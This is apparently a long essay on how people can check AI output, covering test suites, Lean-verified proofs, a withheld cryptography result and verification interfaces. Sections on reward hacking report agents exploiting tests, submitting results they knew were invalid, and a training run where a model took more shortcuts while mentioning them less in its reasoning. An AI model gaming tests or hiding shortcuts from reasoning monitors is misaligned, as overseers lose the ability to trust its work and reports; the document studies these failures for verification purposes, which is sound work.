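In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, the projects' own tests caught 59% of planted faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. Some planted changes make no difference to what a program does, so no test could catch them. Among the faults that at least one test caught, including tests that a model wrote to catch them, the projects' own tests caught about 78%, 74% and 21%. The researchers chose changes that the existing tests didn't fully cover, so those tests probably catch a larger share of faults elsewhere.

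Planted faults are usually small errors in existing code. A model may also misunderstand the request or leave something out, for example by fixing a double charge for card payments but not for bank transfers. Changing one line of the card code does not reproduce that kind of error. If the same model writes the tests, it may leave bank transfers out of those too.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, using faults that five models had made. They picked sets of model-written tests that caught as many planted faults as possible. On average, for 32% of the models' own faults, these tests made the faulty program give a different output from a correct one. But they flagged the output as wrong for only 1% to 2% of the faults, mostly because the tests' expected values were wrong. If code had an 80% chance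 of being correct before testing, passing tests with a 2% catch rate would raise that chance only to 80.3%. When the researchers hid the faulty code and had a model write the expected values from the task description, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

That catch rate understates how often ordinary errors are caught, because the researchers first removed 43,272 of the 73,785 faulty programs as too easy to catch and then kept only the hardest fault per task for each model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) also cites research in which catching planted faults correlated with catching real ones. A project that keeps a history of its bugs can get a better estimate by reintroducing old errors, especially ones AI agents made, and counting how many its tests catch.

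Researchers can also plant faults where the tests are weakest. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, showed a model the existing tests for standard programming problems and asked for faults that would slip past them. On two sets of problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the resulting programs passed the existing tests but failed a more thorough check. This is a good way to find missing tests, but it can't measure what share of errors a set of tests catches, because the model designed these faults to get past the tests.

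### How often models exploit tests

Planting faults measures how well tests catch honest mistakes. An agent can also get tests to pass without doing the work they are meant to check, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for this. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models with rates close to zero used exploits more often when the tasks were harder, so a low rate on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones.

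*BAITBENCH* (2026) found a much higher rate. Researchers planted an optional shortcut in its machine-learning tasks, and judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. The two figures measure different things, because an agent that is always offered a shortcut has more chances to take one. Neither figure gives the rate in ordinary programming, where many tasks offer no useful shortcut.

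Securing the test environment seems to work better than asking models for honest work. In Thaman's experiments, simple changes to the environment cut exploitation by 88% without lowering task success. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results reduced exploitation by only 6.2 percentage points. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that some models can recognise that they are in a benchmark and still exploit it.

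Another safeguard is to hide some tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for large programming projects, so an agent that satisfies only the visible tests will do worse on the hidden ones. Hidden tests may add little if the code is already inspected. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) observed explicit exploitation by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An AI judge caught the clear cases so well that hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

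### Whether written reasoning is evidence

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a shortcut that the final report leaves out. In Thaman's study, 72% of the runs with an exploit included an explicit rationale for it in the reasoning. A reader who finds such a passage has a strong reason to reject the work. Not finding one is weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut, and training can weaken that evidence further.

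*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

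*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. During the run, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often and looked cleaner, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, so the work probably got worse. In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

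Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of its runs and never reports one it didn't take. If its reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the probability that it took one would fall from 10% to about 1.2% at the first rate of silence, but only to about 3.9% at the later rate. Reading the reasoning would still help, but a user who relied on the first rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

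The value of written reasoning depends on whether a reader can check its steps. Suppose the hotel's agent writes that three nights at £120 with a 10% discount cost £324. Anyone can redo the calculation, and it is right whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. The reader still has to look up the room price and the discount, because those figures could be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. Similarly, in a machine-checked mathematical proof, a program checks every step.

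But if the agent writes "I went through all 40 invoices and found no other double charges", it is reporting its own actions, and both its reasoning and its final message are testimony. The owner can check the claim against a log of the files the agent opened, or search the invoices independently. Such reports may also become less complete as models change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra can work partly outside the step-by-step reasoning that most such models use.

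An agent's explanation of a cause can look like a checkable step when it is only a guess. In 25 of the claims Yang and colleagues classified, an agent presented a cause as established without evidence that ruled out other causes. One agent blamed a particular audio component for a silent player, although faults elsewhere could also have explained what it observed. Suppose the hotel's agent writes that guests pay twice because the payment button sends two requests. A programmer can test this by blocking the second request on the old version and making the booking again. If the guest still pays twice, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

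## Checking formal proofs and results that cannot be published

The hotel's tests can cover only some of its possible bookings, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. A reader who follows each step of a proof can accept the conclusion without trusting the author. But AI models now write proofs too long for anyone to read. In December 2026, two AI companies also announced a mathematical discovery without publishing any evidence for it.

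### Proofs that need no trust in the author

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof *transferable* if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The expert uses background knowledge but does not rely on the author's word, so they could learn the theorem even from someone they considered a liar.

Easwaran was answering a challenge from the philosopher Don Fallis about tests for prime numbers. Searching a very large number for factors takes too long. The Miller-Rabin test picks a smaller number at random and uses it in a quick calculation. A prime always passes. If the large number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers will make it fail, so its chance of passing *k* random tests is at most 1/4^*k*. For 15 tests, that is less than one in a billion.

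Mathematicians don't accept passing a probabilistic test 15 times as a proof that a number is prime. Fallis objected that they accept proofs that are much less certain. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, rests on about 10,000 pages by dozens of authors, and those pages almost certainly contain some invalid steps.

Easwaran grants this and says the difference is that a reader can check all 15 calculations but not whether the author chose the numbers at random. For example, 221 isn't prime, since it is 13 × 17, and it passes the test with only six of the 220 smaller numbers. An author who knew those six could present 21, 47, 174 and 200 and truthfully report four passes, although a number that isn't prime would pass four random tests at most once in 256 times. The reader therefore needs the author's word about how the numbers were chosen.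 The reader doesn't need it for a failure, because a single number that makes 221 fail proves that 221 isn't prime, however the author found that number.

Readers could also run the test with their own random numbers. They would then be producing new evidence instead of following the author's proof, so Easwaran's distinction still holds. But new evidence is just as useful to someone who only wants to know whether a model is right that a number is prime. The test takes only a moment, so the claim is easy to check even though its author's argument isn't transferable.

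In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro doubts that mathematicians insist on transferability. They accept some proofs with serious mistakes, provided that other experts can repair them without inventing significant new mathematics. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, yet mathematicians credit him with the proof. A proof with a wrong step cannot convince a careful reader as written, so it isn't transferable until someone repairs it. D'Alessandro proposes a weaker requirement, corrigibility.

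He seems right about what mathematicians do. In a survey he cites, about half of journal editors said that referees should check some of a paper's arguments in detail but not necessarily all. A reader of a published proof therefore often relies on specialists' testimony that any mistakes are minor. That custom is harder to maintain now that models can produce papers faster than specialists can read them. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Three have since been retracted over a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. None of the three came with a machine-checked proof.

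### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how much the work of writing formal proofs has changed. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using Lean, the proof language most popular among mathematicians.

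This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem both_ways (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the *formal statement* that, for any two claims *p* and *q*, if *h* is a proof of "*p* and *q*", then "*q* and *p*" is also true. The second line is the *proof term*, an object that records the proof. The proof *h* is a pair, a proof of *p* followed by a proof of *q*, and the term swaps the two.

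A program called the *kernel* then works out what the term proves and compares this with the statement. Here `h.2` proves *q* and `h.1` proves *p*, so the pair proves "*q* and *p*", and the kernel accepts it. If the second line were `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the term would prove "*p* and *q*", which doesn't match the statement, so the kernel would reject it.

People and AI models write short instructions, which other parts of Lean expand into a long proof term. Readers don't have to trust those parts to be free of errors, or the model to be careful and honest, because the kernel checks the finished term regardless of where it came from. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof.

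### What a user must still trust or inspect

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's example is the statement that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but in Lean 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and its author would discover the mistake when they could not prove it.

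A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) introduces one on purpose into Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis used such a subtraction in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied his version for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernels accepted the proof, correctly, because it did prove the statement he had written.

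A short statement can also depend on long definitions. In November 2026, the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose contents experts check. Sometimes the code proves a different result from the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

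The reader next checks the axioms, the assumptions that a proof starts from. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author could add a false one. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether the author skipped any step with the placeholder `sorry`.

The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. A disproof in the form of a starting number would have been much harder to fake, since anyone can apply the Collatz rule. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug within days. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean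 unless someone asked it to.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two checkers, included with Lean since October, that have correctness proofs of their own. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that anything it accepts holds in standard set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but users must still trust that set theory is consistent and that the software that builds and runs con-leche works. The other, con-ron, is a translation into a different programming language, and the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

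Finally, a computer can malfunction or check the wrong file. Repeating the check on another machine and comparing digital fingerprints of the files remove most of that risk.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He published it only as Lean code, 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

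As testimony, the announcement was easy to doubt, because the problem had gone unsolved for more than 150 years and the speaker worked for the company whose product had helped to solve it. The files made those doubts irrelevant within a day. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

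| What could have been wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement |
| The proof uses extra assumptions | Checkers listed the axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones |
| A kernel accepts a false step | Lean's own kernel and several independent ones all accepted the proof |
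| A machine or file is faulty | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof |

The statement is short enough to read: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib 16 months before the proof appeared, so it is very unlikely that anyone shaped the statement to suit the proof. The release also proves a more general hypothesis about Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Those statements were new, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out, so they needed a fresh reading. Together, the statements come to twenty-odd lines, which are all that a person has to read of the 17 million, apart from the library definitions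 they use.

A computer can do the rest of the checking. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that con-leche checked the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. The check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most home computers have, but a university can easily provide it. Two older copies of the verified checkers declined the proof because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in it, not because they found an error. The newer con-leche could handle that definition.

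Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes another set of checks, run at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. The next day it passed Rubinstein's checks too, including a five-hour run through six kernels. Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the checks.

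Most people who believe the result haven't run a checker themselves. They rely on testimony from Sutherland, Rubinstein and others, much as readers of a medical paper rely on the people who ran the trial. But these witnesses used separate machines and different checkers, and a sceptic with a large enough computer can rerun the check instead of relying on their testimony.

Checking the proof and understanding it have turned out to be separate tasks. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, but it still reduced the argument to 13 hypotheses that it did not prove, and it relied on the Lean code for parts of them. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components, but it also relies on the Lean checks for the argument as a whole.

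A successful formal check also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper finds that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true if the formal statement expresses it correctly, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof has to check that step separately.

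### Whether a proof nobody can survey is transferable

Reading the 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, and nobody understands Lean at that speed. Philosophers faced a smaller version of the problem after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than people could by hand.

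Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditional proofs are *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read through and understand the whole argument. Because the four-colour proof is not surveyable, Tymoczko concluded that belief in it rests partly on a kind of experiment, in which people run a machine and observe the result. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius named Simon, who publishes many brilliant proofs and then begins to fill gaps by saying he has checked the step himself. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" played much the same role, though people have better reasons to trust computers than to trust Simon.

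Tyler Burge, by contrast, argued in 1998 that his Acceptance Principle, the presumptive right to believe what one is told, covers computers as well as people. On his view, a mathematician who reads the output of a computer proof can know the theorem *a priori*, meaning that the justification doesn't rest on experience. Seeing the screen gives access to the result, as seeing a page gives access to a written proof, but it isn't part of the evidence.

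The July kernel bug supports Tymoczko on this point. People learned of the fault by finding a false proof that a trusted program accepted, and they learn about the faults of any machine in the same way. Burge can reply that his principle already allows for reasons to doubt, and that tests with independent checkers have since resolved this one. But those tests were themselves further runs of programs, so the belief still seems to rest partly on experience. Much the same is true of a long proof checked by hand, since the person checking it relies on paper to preserve the earlier steps.

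The comparison with Simon fits Claude better than it fits Lean. A user who accepts a theorem because Claude reports having proved it is in the same position as the Martians. Using Lean is like giving Simon's work to a clerk who knows no mathematics beyond the rules but can check every line. The Martians would have to trust the clerk, but they could hire several who had never met and test them with false proofs.

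The Riemann proof meets one part of Easwaran's standard and fails another. How Claude found the steps doesn't matter, so the proof doesn't share the defect of the 15 random tests. An expert also wouldn't have to take any single step on trust, which is how Easwaran defends proofs too long for one mathematician to check. But no expert can become convinced merely by considering all the steps, because nobody can consider them all. The proof is therefore transferable piece by piece, or to someone with a computer, but not as a whole to someone working alone. This limit matters to mathematicians who want to understand why the hypothesis is true, but it gives other people very little reason to doubt that it is.

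### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, 2026, two weeks after the Riemann proof, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a mathematical result, with no files for the public to check. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They added that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency designed to withstand quantum computers.

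They had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the attack would help criminals before anyone could replace the affected systems. But secrecy left outsiders with only three kinds of indirect support.

The first was the companies' own word. Two companies that find similar flaws independently are better evidence than one, but outsiders also had only the companies' word that they worked independently. Both companies gain prestige when people believe their models can do such things, and Hume advised less trust in witnesses who have an interest in what they claim. But the companies would also lose a great deal if governments found that they had invented a security threat.

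Officials with access to more information provided the second. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he declined to name the algorithms. This is expert testimony from people with no AI model to sell, but the centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its confirmation adds a lot if its own mathematicians worked through the evidence, and much less if it was passing on an American assessment, as Carol and Bob passed on Eve's.

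The official accounts also differed in tone. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a notice one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, but an outsider cannot tell without the details.

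The third was costly action. Both companies brought forward the date for moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Such action is evidence for a claim to the extent that people would be unlikely to take it if the claim were false. The inference is somewhat weaker here because quantum computers would have forced the companies to make the change eventually. Part of their promise will become checkable, because anyone who connects to a company's public website can see which encryption method the connection uses.

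Whether this support is enough depends on the decision. Suppose moving early would cost a network operator £200,000 and prevent a £10 million loss if attackers found the weakness before the operator would otherwise have moved. Moving early is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 2%, so the operator can act on testimony that falls far short of proof. The statement is less useful to someone who holds bitcoin, because they can't tell from it whether the discovery affects elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics that bitcoin's signatures rely on. A mathematician who wanted to build on the discovery couldn't use the statement at all.

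### Showing that a claim is true without revealing why

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green one that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, suspects that they are the same colour. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would get 20 rounds right about once in a million. After 20 right answers, Ben has excellent evidence that the colours differ, yet he still doesn't know which ball is red.

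A video of this would not convince anyone else, because Ana and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Only Ben knows that the coin toss was real, which is the same problem as with the 15 random tests. Cryptographers solve it by replacing the coin with a public calculation whose results the prover can't practically control, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check.

An AI company could in principle use such a file to show that it knows a secret key it should not have been able to find. Naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, but the company could prove that it had broken at least one of ten listed algorithms without revealing which. If the weakness is still too theoretical to break a real key, the company could instead prove that it has a formal proof of the weakness that a Lean kernel would accept.

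This approach has several limits. Someone has to put the claim in exact mathematical form, and "weaknesses in some of the cryptography" is not nearly precise enough. Even confirming only that an attack exists encourages others to search for it. Secrecy can also fail for other reasons. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google kept a breakthrough in quantum computing secret to prevent misuse, and that this backfired. Zero-knowledge proofs are also a form of cryptography themselves. Many of the most compact ones rely on elliptic curves, so if the undisclosed weakness lies there, someone who knew it might forge the proof. Other designs avoid elliptic curves, but outsiders can't tell which designs are safe until they know what is broken.

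The same technique can show which model produced an ordinary chatbot answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. The proofs add 70 to 95 times overhead, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Such a proof would confirm to the letting agent that today's answer came from the model that got 30 leases right, but the agent would still have to open the lease to check the notice period.

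## Designing interfaces that make checking cheap

The letting agent can check a notice period in seconds if the lease opens at the right clause, but may need ten minutes to find that clause in a 40-page document. In the £20 example, checking was worthwhile only if the answer was less than 97.8% likely to be right. If a better interface cut the cost of the same check to £2, that threshold would rise to about 99.8%. It would then be worth checking an answer that was 99% likely to be right, which the user should previously have accepted without checking.

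An interface should make checking easy enough that people check the claims that matter. A display that only makes an answer look better supported can lead people to check less, because they see less need to.

### Explanations that let people check

By 2023, most experiments had found that explanations helped people spot bad advice from AI systems less than many researchers had hoped. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld looked for *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

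Fok and Weld's table of past studies has 29 entries. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, usually because it only listed what had influenced the AI, such as certain words in a review. Of those 24, 21 showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but they also showed it when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation. All five entries in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementary performance. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, which weakens this evidence.

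Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's claim but not refute it, because a bad path doesn't show that the maze has no way out.

Highlighting a passage in a source can be enough to answer one question but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can show where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't establish whether the critic liked the film, because the verdict may come in the last line.

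A checkable explanation can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose a person labels 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%, but the person can always tell from the explanation whether the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's 10 right answers in every 100 and labels the other 90 images, getting 72 right, for a combined accuracy of 82%.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 participants on how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects people's reliance on it. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI gave the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

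On small and medium mazes, seeing the path drawn made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, which are tedious to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 participants accepted no wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze instead of one cent.

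These results suggest that people rely on wrong answers partly because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, and that a designer can change this. But every wrong path in the experiments contained a visible error, and a language model's wrong explanation may not. The blue line also required software that could already detect that the path was illegal, and a developer with software that reliable could withhold the wrong answers instead.

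### Passages compared with explanations

Later experiments used language models and ordinary documents. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group got the whole article, another got the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third got a language model's explanation of the answer.

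People given the three paragraphs were faster than people given the whole article and about as accurate. People given explanations were also faster, but they missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so this result applies mainly to one-sided explanations. For complicated answers, the whole article may still be the best choice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not increase overreliance. Participants could also open two passages of evidence for each claim. 64% opened both every time, and only three never opened any. Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is easy to open and people read it, though people at work have less reason to check so carefully.

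More accurate models don't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge a model's answers to competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that seeing the reasoning helped.

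In larger tests that used AI judges instead of people, the most accurate of seven models tended to write the justifications that were least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Changing the style or calibrating the wording did not help, but adding new information did. For maths, the new information came from comparing several attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions it came from an outside fact-check. This supports Fok and Weld's argument, since a reader needs something to check the answer against and the model's own reasoning often doesn't provide it.

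### Matching claims with evidence

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, present an interface for questions about research papers. It works in three stages.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model lists the claims in each paper, and software finds sentences in the paper that resemble each claim.
2. When the user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into separate claims.
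3. A model pairs the answer's claims with the papers' claims.

Clicking on a claim in the answer shows its match and the supporting sentences. Relevant claims that the answer omitted appear on red cards, so the user can see some omissions as well as errors.

Twenty-six NASA researchers each did two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source links, which showed the passage behind a sentence when the user clicked it. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI draft about Mars missions.

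Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with source links (3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they edited the draft about as much. On a scale where 1 means a participant left the draft unedited, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with source links, which is not a significant difference. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable. They complained of clutter, and a new question took about 90 seconds to answer. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

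Nobody counted how many errors the participants found. Their lower trust could have been a sensible response to a poor draft, or it could have been unnecessary suspicion, and some of the sentences they left unchanged may have been correct. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from engaging with the system, so PaperTrail might have looked worse with everyone included.

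PaperTrail guarantees that the supporting sentences come from the papers, but they may not support the answer, because a model decides which claims match. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the method for extracting claims recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked, so some omissions will not have a red card.

### Finding a short excerpt that gives the same answer

A user can ask a model which sentences it based its answer on, but those sentences may not be enough to reproduce the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested this in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. When they gave GPT-4o only the sentences it had named, it reached the same answer 74% of the time. Their system, BLIP, looks for an excerpt that is enough for the model to reach the same answer.

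1. The model answers the question from the whole document.
2. BLIP divides the document into blocks, ranks them by relevance, and puts the same question to the model with selected blocks until the answer matches the original.
3. It then removes sentences and asks again, until it can't remove any single sentence without changing the answer.

For research papers, the final excerpts were typically about 4% of the text. Finding one took around eight seconds and cost slightly more than answering the original question.

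Eight participants rated the excerpts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in supporting the answer, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by ordinary retrieval software. Without a useful excerpt, they typically ran two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. The ratings don't show whether the excerpts helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

BLIP guarantees that the same model gives an equivalent answer when given only the excerpt. This guarantee depends partly on a language model's judgement of whether differently worded answers are equivalent. BLIP doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, and the excerpt can even omit the text that shows it is wrong. Suppose clause 12 of a lease sets a notice period of two months, and an amendment on page 38 changes it to three. A model that misses the amendment answers "two months". Removing the amendment doesn't change that answer, so BLIP removes it, and the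 letting agent sees only clause 12.

### Colouring doubtful claims

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that directs readers to the doubtful parts of a summary. It splits each sentence into claims and retrieves related sentences from the sources. A language model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and the tool colours the sentence accordingly.

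In one example, a summary says that Hurricane Harvey strengthened over unusually warm water and came ashore as a Category 5 storm. The sentence appears partly green and partly red. Clicking the sentence separates its two claims, and clicking the second claim leads to source sentences that describe a Category 4 storm.

The researchers tested three ways of arranging 60 source documents on the screen, with 18 participants. When the documents were arranged by their relation to the summary, participants scored an average of 8.6 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for a plain list, and took about 8 minutes instead of 12. They improved most clearly on tasks such as identifying the topics in the documents, and little, if at all, at finding contradicted or unsupported claims. All three arrangements used the same colours, so the study can't show whether the colours help. A model assigned the labels, so a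 claim marked green can still be false.

### Guarantees by construction

Some designs prevent a particular error by having ordinary software supply part of the answer. To quote a lease, for example, the model writes only a reference, such as "clause 12, second sentence", and the software copies the words from the file. This guarantees that the copied words match the file. It also rules out invented quotations like those in the Delaware brief, provided that the interface allows quotation marks only around copied text. It doesn't guarantee that the sentence supports the claim, that the next sentence doesn't qualify it, or that the file is the signed version of the lease. This design would still allow the misleading quotation from Hartley's standing-desk trial.

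Software can treat numbers in the same way. The model writes a reference to a spreadsheet cell, and the software inserts the value or calculates a total from a formula. This guarantees that the figure matches the cell and that the arithmetic follows the formula, but the model may still have chosen the wrong cell or formula, or the data may be wrong. If a sentence about August links to the cell for July, the number is copied accurately but the sentence is false. Clicking the number should therefore show the cell with its row and column headings, so that the reader can see the mistake.

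A link to a cell also doesn't show what the model did to the data beforehand, such as deleting rows. *Vibe Analysis* (2026), an interview study of people who make data visualisations, reports that almost half of them used spot checks or summary statistics to verify AI output. It recommends tools that show what the model did to the data, so users don't have to search the code for mistakes.

An agent that repairs the hotel's booking site can deliver a recording of a test booking, a screenshot of the £120 charge and a log of its commands. If separate software captures these and the agent can't edit them, they guarantee that those commands ran and that the screen showed those images at that time, but not that the recorded site was the version guests use, that other bookings work, or that the bank took only one payment. The agent might also show only the screenshots that look good. The interface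 can keep the full recording and link each claim in the report to the relevant moment, so the owner can check one booking without watching an hour of video.

### One false claim among ten

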